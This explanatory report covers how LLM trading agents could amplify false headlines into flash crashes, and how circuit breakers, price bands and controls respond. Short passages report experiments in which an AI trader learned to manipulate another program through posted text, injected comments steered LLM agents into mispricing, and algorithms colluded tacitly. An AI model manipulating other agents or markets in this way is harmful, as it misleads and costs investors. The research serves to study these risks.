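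Gemini's memory of the 2013 hack certainly affected its decisions. The version of the AP tweet in the table says "the President" where the original said "Barack Obama". Gemini sold in 96% of decisions with the changed wording but only 28% with the original, and most of its other replies to the original mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. A test that replays a famous hoax word for word can therefore make a model look much more sceptical than it would be about a new one.

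DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline reported a cut in the company's forecast or the resignation of its chief executive, even with a prompt that imitated a team of analysts and a risk manager. Wang and Saxena conclude that a team of agents ending in a single trader would react like a single model. This conclusion is probably too strong, because in their other paper a real team with an aggregator changed its decision in only 9% of cases, compared with 75% for a single model.

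### The arithmetic of the simulated market

The simulated stock is worth exactly $100 and trades for one hour in steps of one second. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. For every dollar that the price is too low, they buy 80 shares a second. Under steady selling, the price therefore stops falling once these traders buy as fast as others sell:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

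This sum is easy to compare with the simulation, because $1 is 1% of the price.

| Sellers | Shares | Time | Shares per second | Fall from the sum | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate sell program | 120,000 | 600 seconds | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Large sell program | 220,000 | 300 seconds | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 400 agents after the headline | 112,000 | 240 seconds | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

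Four hundred agents with 300 shares each hold 120,000 shares in total. The third row has slightly fewer because each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving the headline, matching the proportion of published designs that read news. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes, roughly the time TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, needed for one.

The sum works well for the two sell programs, which sell at a steady pace, but it badly underestimates the agents' effect. An agent sells all 300 shares in one order, which lowers the price before the value traders can respond. In a calm market, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so one order lowers it by 12 cents. When prices become volatile, the simulation raises this impact up to fivefold to represent a thinning order book, so the same order can lower the price by as much as 60 cents. Five such orders in quick succession would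 take the price about $3 below the sum's estimate, which accounts for most of the difference.

A further test supports this explanation. When Wang and Saxena kept the price impact constant, 200 agents never caused a crash, but they did in 93% of comparable runs with a thinning order book.

To save time, the simulated agents mostly follow probabilities measured in advance instead of calling an LLM for each decision. In a check with more than 10,000 live calls to Luna, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all five runs with 400, as often as it did with the stored probabilities.

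### Crashes with and without a feedback loop

Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused one in the following share of runs, and the rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points:

| Agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

Three hundred agents hold fewer shares than the moderate sell program sells, but they lower the price by more than the program's 2.6% because they sell faster and in larger pieces. With 400 agents, the investors who own the agents lose 5.2% of the value of their holdings compared with keeping the shares. Someone who sold the stock short before posting the headline would profit from these sales without hacking any agents.

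These crashes can happen without a feedback loop. Luna's agents ignore prices, yet 300 of them crash the market in every run. It is enough for many agents to receive the same text and respond in the same way at about the same time. For the same reason, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents always crash the market after the AP tweet, while Luna's agents do not.

The loop does appear without false news, when the agents see only a falling price. The moderate sell program becomes a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, because the first losses prompt some agents to sell and their sales cause losses for others. The large sell program, which imitates the Flash Crash of 2010, lowers the price by 9.2% on its own, by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and by 23.7% with 800. Luna's agents make no difference to the outcome of either sell program.

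The results for selling on price alone depend on fewer observations, with only nine answers behind each probability. Wang and Saxena drew new samples from those answers to see how much the results changed. The 17.3% figure stayed between 15.8 and 18.1% in most samples. For 800 Gemini agents facing the moderate sell program, the crash rate ranged from 0 to 100%, so that result is very uncertain.

A faster model makes this loop worse. When the DeepSeek agents decide every minute instead of every four minutes, the large sell program lowers the price by 35.9%.

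### Which assumptions matter most

Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time. The first two columns of figures show the share of headline runs with a flash crash, and the last shows the fall when 400 agents face the large sell program. All rows use DeepSeek's probabilities unless labeled otherwise.

| Setting | 200 agents | 400 agents | Fall with the large sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
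| Each agent has its own cycle, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |

(With twice as many value traders, the large sell program lowers the price by 4.6% without any agents, so they still nearly double the fall.)

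The timing of the agents' cycles matters most. In the main setting, every agent has a cycle of exactly four minutes, but real agents run on different schedules and hardware. When the cycles vary, the sales spread out, and 400 agents crash the market in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the market still crashes in 97% of runs, so varied cycles raise the number of agents needed for a crash but don't remove the risk.

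That number also grows in proportion to the depth of the market, so a market five times as deep needs about 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the accounts with AI trading agents that Robinhood reported in September 2026. But all 1,500 would have to react like the same model and each hold $30,000 of the same stock, which is a lot for one private investor. If each held $10,000, it would take three times as many agents to sell the same number of shares. The main setting describes a thinly traded stock, and the largest US stocks are far more than five times as deep.

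The simulation doesn't include a denial, but adding one might help less than expected. The first clear correction of the AP tweet came after 2 minutes and 12 seconds. If the agents read the news at evenly spaced times over four minutes, 55% would have read the tweet by then. Their orders would arrive at the same rate as in the simulation, but for less time. Since the depth of the fall depends mainly on that rate, the correction would probably make the crash shorter more than it made it shallower. A denial that took 20 minutes, like the White House's in April 2025, would come too late for any of these agents.

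### Three controls and a stop-loss

Wang and Saxena tested three controls, each of which works without asking the LLM for a decision:

- An order freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- Hard limits cap an agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.
- Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

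None of the 15 academic designs reviewed describes a freeze that works without the LLM. The table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Moderate sell program | Large sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
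| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In the simulation, corroboration fully protects against the false headline because nobody confirms it, but it doesn't help when agents sell in response to prices. If corroboration fails for a random half of 400 agents, the market still crashes in 88% of runs, about the same rate as with 200 unprotected agents. Real failures may not be random. For example, when CNBC and Reuters repeated the tariff headline in April 2025, every program that accepted a second outlet as confirmation could have failed at once.

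The order freeze is the most useful single control because it does not depend on why the price is falling. Hard limits alone act too late for some headline crashes, since the agents sell before any of them has lost 3%. In these runs every agent has the same controls. If only some brokers adopted them, the remaining agents could still sell together. (A simulated version of the US exchanges' pause for single stocks never started after the headline.)

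The hard limit stops an agent from trading but does not sell its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the shares, at the same 3% threshold. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed the price below other agents' limits and caused more sales. In the toy model of a feedback loop, this corresponds to a *g* far above 1.

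Speed makes the collapse worse. Agents that wait for an LLM spread their sales over four minutes, but stop-losses trigger sales immediately. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48, even at the calm-market impact of $0.0004 per share. The order freeze did not help against the large sell program because the stop-losses bypass it. A stop-loss that is sensible for one investor, whose sale hardly moves the price, is dangerous when many investors use it.

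The controls have drawbacks. The freeze starts when the price falls by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. I estimate from the model's settings that this threshold is roughly 15 cents.

One agent's sell order lowers the price by 12 cents, so two sales close together can trigger a freeze on an ordinary day. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents trigger 0.6 freezes on average, which stop new orders for about six minutes in total. Gemini agents trade more and trigger 2.4 freezes, which stop new orders for about 24 minutes. A threshold of five standard deviations reduces the time without new orders to about 2 minutes for DeepSeek and 15 for Gemini. Combined with the hard limits, a freeze at that threshold still keeps every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

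A freeze could trap investors in a stock whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this with true news that cut the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did 4 to 6 percentage points worse than if they had kept the stock. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

### Why more agents do not average out their mistakes

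In a large crowd, one trader's mistaken purchase often meets another's mistaken sale, and the mistakes cancel. Jillian Ross and colleagues explain in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* why this may fail for LLMs. They split each agent's order into a part that corrects the gap between the price and the true value, and a remainder. If each remainder has variance *σ*² and any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average across *N* agents is

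(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The formula comes from adding *N* variances of *σ*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*², then dividing by *N*². The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, leaving the second as a floor.

Suppose each agent's order is typically wrong by 10 shares. The typical error in the average order is then:

| Agents | No correlation | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
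| 1 | 10 shares | 10 shares |
| 100 | 1 share | 5.1 shares |
| 10,000 | 0.1 shares | 5.0 shares |

With 10,000 agents, the combined error is typically 1,000 shares if the agents' errors are independent and 50,000 shares if the correlation between them is 0.25. When there are many agents, even a modest correlation accounts for most of the combined error.

To measure the correlation between models, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and had a floor of 0.010 for a large group, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. Begin and colleagues, cited by Wang and Saxena, found that ten LLM forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 by the same calculation.

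More capable models also behaved more alike. Scores on two general tests, neither about finance, explained 47% and 58% of the differences between pairs of models when combined with whether both models came from the same company. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself.

This result warrants some caution, partly because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and so are not independent observations. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which removes random variation and makes the models look more alike than they would in single decisions. The remainder also includes sensible responses to trends or analysts' views, so it is not all error. A better model could have a higher *ρ* but a smaller *σ*², in which case the floor might still fall.

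In *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), 11 LLMs played the minority game, in which each player picks one of two sides and the smaller side wins. The most advanced models' choices had a correlation of about 0.24, while weaker models' choices were almost uncorrelated. But the advanced models herded less when all the players were advanced, so a correlation measured in one group may not apply to another.

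Using models from several companies is therefore only a partial remedy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents also need independent surroundings. Wang and Saxena's results fit this argument. Mixing the three models barely reduced crashes after the headline, because all three sell in response to it. Mixing helped more with the large sell program, because Luna does not sell when prices fall.

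### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Agents that agree can also improve a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They replaced random traders with LLMs, which received an estimate of the true value. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely when there were more LLMs.

They then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. When the true value was $120, an agent that followed the comments would trade on an estimate of about $92 to $96. With the price still near $100, it would sell when it should have bought. In a market made up entirely of LLMs, the gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

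The conditions were extreme because every agent received the same false comments in every round, nobody contradicted them, and the comments included an instruction as well as a claim. The experiment also varied the share of LLMs, not the total number of traders, so it doesn't directly test the formula's prediction about large groups. But it explains why the same agents can make ordinary trading more accurate and a false story more damaging.

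### Evidence that AI agents herd less than people

Hansen and Lee (2025) at the US Federal Reserve reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. Traders are herding when they ignore their own signal to follow the majority.

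Four LLMs followed their own signals in 61 to 97% of decisions on average, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. When the LLMs ignored their signals, they traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

However, the LLMs' independence was partly a mistake. In one example from the updated paper (Hansen and Lee, 2026), the price was about 62 after a series of trades that were mostly purchases. One model considered only the 70% accuracy of its own signal, so it valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Counting the earlier purchases as evidence would have raised these values to 96 and 83. Both are above the price, so buying was the better choice either way, but the model planned to sell after a bad signal.

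When the prompt told the models when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit roughly quadrupled. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might remove some of the independence that makes these results reassuring. The models also had human-like weaknesses. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they chose the opposite of what the signal implied in a quarter of decisions. This result came from one older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

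Hansen and Lee's result is consistent with the simulated crashes, because acting independently of other traders helps only if the agents have different information. Hansen and Lee's traders have different private signals, so their decisions vary when they follow those signals. In Wang and Saxena's market, almost everyone receives the same headline. Luna's agents never copy other traders, so they do not herd in Hansen and Lee's sense, but they still sell together.

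Experiments with whole markets give mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite Henning and colleagues, who found that LLM traders kept prices close to the asset's true value. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of LLMs settled on the right price less reliably than markets of people. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), LLMs predicted that recent price trends would continue, as many people do, and traded on those predictions more consistently than people. That tendency would strengthen a feedback loop, though the researchers could change it by editing the prompt. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with LLM traders will form a bubble.

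### Speculators that profit from trend followers

Some trading software learns by trial and error instead of reading text. In this method, called reinforcement learning, an algorithm develops its own strategy by receiving rewards for profitable trades. The difference matters for stability. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which LLMs and reinforcement learning algorithms acted as investors deciding whether to withdraw their money. The LLMs stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, while the reinforcement learning algorithms acted in unison more and often all withdrew too early.

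Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. In the first, several algorithms with private information about an asset learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would. This raised their joint profits but made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. When market noise was low, each algorithm learned that trading more aggressively would move the price past a threshold and provoke aggressive trading by the others.

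The second simulation used algorithms that could plan ahead, in a market that also contained trend followers, who buy because prices are rising. After good news, the algorithms bought more than the news justified. The trend followers joined in and pushed the price even higher, and the algorithms sold to them before it fell. Dou (2026) adds in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the algorithms settle on this strategy when trend following is strong.

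Wang and Saxena assume that traders who know the true value always push the price back towards it. Dou and Goldstein's speculators also know the value, but they make money by first pushing the price away from it. If enough informed traders did this, a false headline could have a larger and longer effect than the simulated crashes suggest. No study here combines the two models.

Goldstein argues that results from such simulations should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know that they are in an experiment. The results may still not carry over, because the algorithms learned in a simulated market whose rules the researchers chose, while a real market changes as other traders adapt.

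A trading program can also learn to influence other programs through the text they trade on. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled an LLM that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to manipulate another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in real markets. Economists could apply existing measures of herding to trading records, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had used them on live trading by AI agents.

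## Circuit breakers and trading halts

The order freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation would run at a broker or inside a trading system, but exchanges already have their own pauses. A *circuit breaker* is an exchange rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far. US exchanges have one for the whole market and one for single stocks, and their staff can also halt a stock because of news about the company.

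### Three ways to stop trading

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped more than 20% in a day, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Halts now depend on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
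| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, according to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. To restart trading in a stock, Nasdaq holds an auction to find the single price at which the most shares can trade. If that price is more than 5% from the last sale, Nasdaq extends the halt by five minutes and widens the permitted price range.

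The rule for single stocks, *Limit Up-Limit Down* (LULD), blocks trades outside a moving price band. The website of the LULD Plan gives the formula:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades in the previous five minutes, but it changes only when the new average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%. The price bands are 5% above and below the reference price for stocks in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, and 10% for most others. Shares that closed at $3 or less the day before have wider bands, and the 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

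Trading continues at first when a stock reaches the band. When the lowest offer to sell is at the lower band, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes if the shares offered there haven't all been bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes.

Exchange staff decide when to call a news halt. The exchange where a company has its main listing makes the decision, and other US markets follow it, according to *Trading Halts and Delays*, a guide for investors. Companies listed on Nasdaq must give its MarketWatch department at least ten minutes' notice of important news, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024). They should also respond to false rumours that affect trading. MarketWatch may call a company when trading in its shares looks unusual. A news halt generally lasts no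 more than 30 minutes.

The notice rule could help against forged releases. If a dramatic release appears without prior notice to MarketWatch, the staff have a reason to doubt it before anyone reaches the company. They still have to see the release and act on that doubt, whereas the other two mechanisms are triggered by price alone.

### How the Flash Crash led to price bands

On 6 May 2010, US shares fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. No false story started the fall. According to the leading explanation, from a joint SEC and CFTC report, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

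At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. This episode is probably the best-known evidence for short pauses, though nobody can know what the price would have done without one.

Most individual stocks had no such pause. Some well-known shares briefly traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide halt did not take effect because it then required a fall of 10%.

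Regulators first added a five-minute pause for stocks that moved 10% in five minutes. Because the pause came only after the price had moved, one mistaken trade could trigger it. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which prevents such trades. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) cites the Flash Crash as the kind of event LULD is meant to address.

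### A fast fall and a slow one

Suppose a large stock has traded at $100 for five minutes. Its reference price is $100, so its lower band is $95.

If the lower price limit is $95, a burst of sell orders that would have pushed the price to $94 in two seconds can push it only to $95. The remaining sell orders wait at that price, and if they are still unfilled after 15 seconds, trading pauses.

Now suppose that the same $6 fall takes four minutes, at $1.50 a minute, with trades arriving evenly. After *t* minutes the price is down by 1.5*t* dollars, and the average over those *t* minutes is down by half as much, 0.75*t*. Those minutes make up *t*/5 of the five-minute window, so the five-minute average is

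100 − 0.75*t* × *t*/5 = 100 − 0.15*t*².

| Minutes | Price | Five-minute average | Reference price in force | Lower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $98.50 | $99.85 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $97.00 | $99.40 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 3 | $95.50 | $98.65 | $99.00 | $94.05 |
| 4 | $94.00 | $97.60 | $98.01 | $93.11 |

The price ends a dollar below the original band, but trading never stops because the falling price has lowered the average, which has lowered the band.

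On the same assumptions, a stock that loses 1.5% a minute is down about 14% after ten minutes without ever touching its band, though one that loses 2% a minute would reach it.

This is partly deliberate. A stock should be able to fall on bad news, and a slower fall gives people more time to decide whether to believe it. But a few minutes may not be enough to expose a false report. The White House took 20 minutes to deny the tariff headline.

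### The same rule in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena added LULD to their simulated market, with a 5% band around the average price of the previous five minutes. They ran the false headline 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents and each of three language models, and trading never paused. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%, compared with 9.6% without the rule. Since trading never paused, the band presumably reduced the fall by blocking some trades. There were also no pauses in 1,500 runs replaying the four historical hoaxes, although in some of those runs Luna's agents mostly held their shares, so there was little selling to pause.

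LULD helped more when the crash began elsewhere, with the large sell program that imitates 2010. Trading paused twice per run.

| Large sell program | Fall |
|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents with LULD | 12.9% |

The pauses therefore removed a little over half of the extra damage the agents caused. During a pause, the agents' orders stayed in the queue, whereas most real traders would use those minutes to reconsider or look for a correction.

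The simulated rule is looser than the real one in some ways and stricter in others. The description of the simulated band does not include the 1% steps. In the worked example, an $8 fall over four minutes would miss a continuously moving band by four cents. With the steps, the price would reach the band after about three minutes and probably trigger a pause. In this respect, the real rule is somewhat stricter than the simulation suggests.

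On the other hand, the real average gives equal weight to each trade rather than each second. Trades usually bunch together in a sell-off, which pulls the average down faster. The simulated market is also about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock. Most such stocks have a 10% band, so a 9.6% fall from $100 would not reach even the starting band of $90. The result that LULD misses the headline crash is therefore probably right for small companies, but less certain for large ones.

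### What halts did in the false-news cases

The exchange halted trading in only two of the five best-documented cases, Emulex and United, and both times the price had already reached or passed its low.

| Case | Halts that could have applied | What happened | Under the rules of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | News halt | Nasdaq halted the stock at $43 | LULD pause, probably at $90 or higher |
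| United, 2008 | News halt | Nasdaq halted the stock about seven minutes after the low | LULD pause within about a minute |
| AP tweet, 2013 | Market-wide halt, single-stock pauses | None triggered | None would trigger |
| Lyft, 2024 | News halt | No halt reported | News halt only |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | Market-wide halt, LULD | No market-wide halt | No market-wide halt |

Emulex fell from $103.94 at 10:13 to $75 at 10:20. If the fall was steady, the stock would have reached a 5% band after just over a minute, near $99, and a 10% band after about three and a half minutes, near $90. Either band would have stopped trading at least 12 minutes before Nasdaq did. But a five-minute pause would have ended by about 10:22, and Bloomberg did not report the hoax until 10:57. The stock would probably have gone through several pauses, each giving Nasdaq another reason to call the company. In the first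 43 minutes, when only the forged press release was out, the price fell too slowly to trigger a pause.

United lost 75% of its value in about three minutes, so its price would have hit even a 10% band within half a minute. The first pause would have ended at about 11:03, or 11:08 with an extension, before Bloomberg carried the denial at 11:16. Again, the price band would have provided time, but somebody would still have needed to check the story. The band would also have protected people from selling at $3 in those first minutes.

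The AP tweet arrived while the rules were changing. The 7% market-wide threshold took effect in April 2013, and Nasdaq's *LULD FAQ* shows that the exchanges planned to phase in LULD from that month. The older 10% pause still applied to most stocks. The market's fall after the tweet was too small to trigger any of these rules, and its fall after the Pentagon image in 2023 was smaller still.

Market-wide halts respond only to falls, so no such rule could have interrupted the tariff rally. LULD works in both directions, but the S&P 500 rose by about 0.6% a minute. At that pace, a stock moving with the index stays about 1.5% above its five-minute average, well inside a 5% band. (Some individual stocks may have risen faster.)

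The fall that followed was also far from triggering a halt. The 7% threshold is measured from the previous close, and the index had peaked 3.4% above that close, so it would have had to fall about 10% from its peak to reach the threshold. After a false rally, the market can therefore fall further before trading stops.

Lyft's error came after the close, when neither LULD nor the market-wide halt applies. Nasdaq could still have halted the stock, since Nasdaq's MarketWatch can act in after-hours trading, according to The National Law Review. A news halt was the right response to a typing error, but someone would have had to spot the error first.

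### The record under stress

Most of what is known about circuit breakers comes from days with real bad news.

| Date | Market | What stopped trading | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2015 | US | 1,278 LULD pauses | Many stocks and funds paused repeatedly |
| 4 and 7 January 2016 | China | A 5% fall, for 15 minutes | Fell to 7% and closed for the day, both times |
| 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | US | A 7% fall, for 15 minutes | S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% |
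| 15 October 2026 | South Korea | An 8% fall, for 20 minutes | Main index closed down 7.5% |

On 24 August 2015 the S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 individual securities, mostly exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying one and selling the other. They couldn't do this reliably while the fund or some of its shares weren't trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. A pause that helps one security can therefore distort the price of another. The exchanges later changed how the limit up-limit down (LULD) rules, which trigger these pauses, set the day's first reference price for a stock that opens without a trade.

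China's market-wide circuit breaker was in force for four trading days. After the 5% halt, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. On 7 January, trading ended for the day after about half an hour. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to information and increased volatility.

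In March 2020 the US market closed down more than 7% on three of the four days when trading was halted. Prices had reason to fall because investors were learning about a pandemic, so these losses don't show that the halts failed, only that a pause won't reverse a fall when the bad news is true. In theory a halt should work better against a false story, because the story can be corrected before trading resumes, but no market-wide halt has yet tested this.

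South Korea has a rule for automated orders. On 15 October 2026 its main index, the KOSPI, opened 5.59% lower as investors sold chip makers. At 9:08 a.m. the exchange suspended program trading for five minutes, as The Korea Times reported in *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Three minutes into the suspension, the index was down 5.05%.

The improvement was brief. The KOSPI and the KOSDAQ, an index of smaller companies, both went on to fall more than 8% and triggered the market-wide breaker, according to Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026). *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) gives the length of the halt as 20 minutes. EconoTimes reported in *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt* (2026) that selling then accelerated in the afternoon. Programs may have had little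 to do with the fall, or five minutes may have been too short to matter, and the index levels alone can't show which.

On 6 November the KOSPI fell more than 8% within three minutes of opening. The exchange then used a circuit breaker for the tenth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The US market-wide breaker stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and 2020.

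### Whether a nearby halt speeds up selling

An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of it.

In the model, a halt forces investors to keep their shares while the news continues to change. That risk makes the shares less attractive, so the price has to fall further before anybody will buy them. The risk, the price swings and the volume of trading all grow as the threshold gets closer.

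Suppose, for illustration, that investors would give up 1% of their shares' value to avoid being stuck in a halt. When the index is down 6%, they see a 20% chance of a halt, which lowers the value of their shares by 0.2%. When the index is down 6.5%, they see a 60% chance, which lowers the value by 0.6%. The extra half-point fall has then caused a further fall of 0.4 points, so *g* in the toy model of a feedback loop is 0.8. If investors would give up only 0.1%, perhaps because the halt is short, *g* is 0.08 and the effect hardly matters.

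Chen and colleagues then looked at E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to its next threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely, as the model predicts. But volatility usually rises when the market falls, whether or not a threshold is near. Volatility also rose faster and faster close to the threshold, which is stronger evidence for the model. However, the S&P 500 has rarely been down by nearly 7%, so this evidence comes from very few days, mainly in March 2020.

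There are other reasons to keep circuit breakers. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a bank run, because people rush to sell when they expect others to sell. A halt is the standard tool against such a run, though the paper also calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied". Chen and colleagues themselves found that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading it stops is useful risk sharing and how much is irrational speculation.

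According to the exchanges that run it, LULD has a better record than the market-wide halts. In a notice published by the SEC, they cite pilot data and studies by the exchanges and SEC staff as showing that LULD dampened volatility. Although the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, the SEC staff were not. A five-minute pause in one stock also gives investors less to fear than a closed market.

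The magnet argument is therefore strongest against tight thresholds and long closures, such as China's. Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider in markets that are normally more volatile, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. In March 2020 he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached its threshold. Korea used its circuit breakers ten times in one year, which suggests that its 8% threshold may be too tight for current volatility, though a wider one would also have let some of those falls go further.

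A circuit-breaker threshold low enough to catch a fall like the one after the false AP tweet would also give investors a reason to sell early on many ordinary days, to avoid being caught in a halt.

### Nights, evenings and other markets

LULD price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Companies typically publish important news outside those hours, according to FINRA's *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions*. Much of the text that could mislead a trading program therefore arrives when no bands are in force.

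New rules cover part of the gap. US exchanges planned to start overnight trading on the evening of Sunday 6 December 2026, as ABC News reported in *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Nasdaq UTP SIP's *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026), a guide from the service that combines quotes and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares, sets out the hours:

| New York time | Price band for single stocks |
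|---|---|
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Fixed, normally 20% |
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | None |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Moving, 5% or 10% for most stocks |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | None |

The overnight band is based on two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. Its lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and its upper limit is 20% above the higher one. Because the band is fixed, it doesn't move down when the price falls slowly. It is also four times as wide as the daytime band for a large stock, and it applies when far fewer people trade. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of total trading in the second quarter of 2026.

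Using two prices lets the band reflect evening news, whether true or false. If a stock closes at $100 and a false report pushes it to $160 by 7:45 p.m., the overnight band runs from $80 to $192, so the price could rise another 20% before reaching the upper limit.

The band is even wider in percentage terms for low-priced shares. For a stock that closes at $1 or more, the band must extend at least $3 from the reference price in each direction. A $5 stock could therefore fall 60% overnight, to $2, without leaving the band.

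Trading does not pause when a stock's price reaches the overnight band. The stock's main exchange can halt trading if it judges this necessary, and the halt lasts for the rest of the night. Such a halt could give a company hours to deny a false story. During its night session, Nasdaq will also follow news halts that other exchanges call for stocks listed on them, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal to Expand Trading Hours* (2026).

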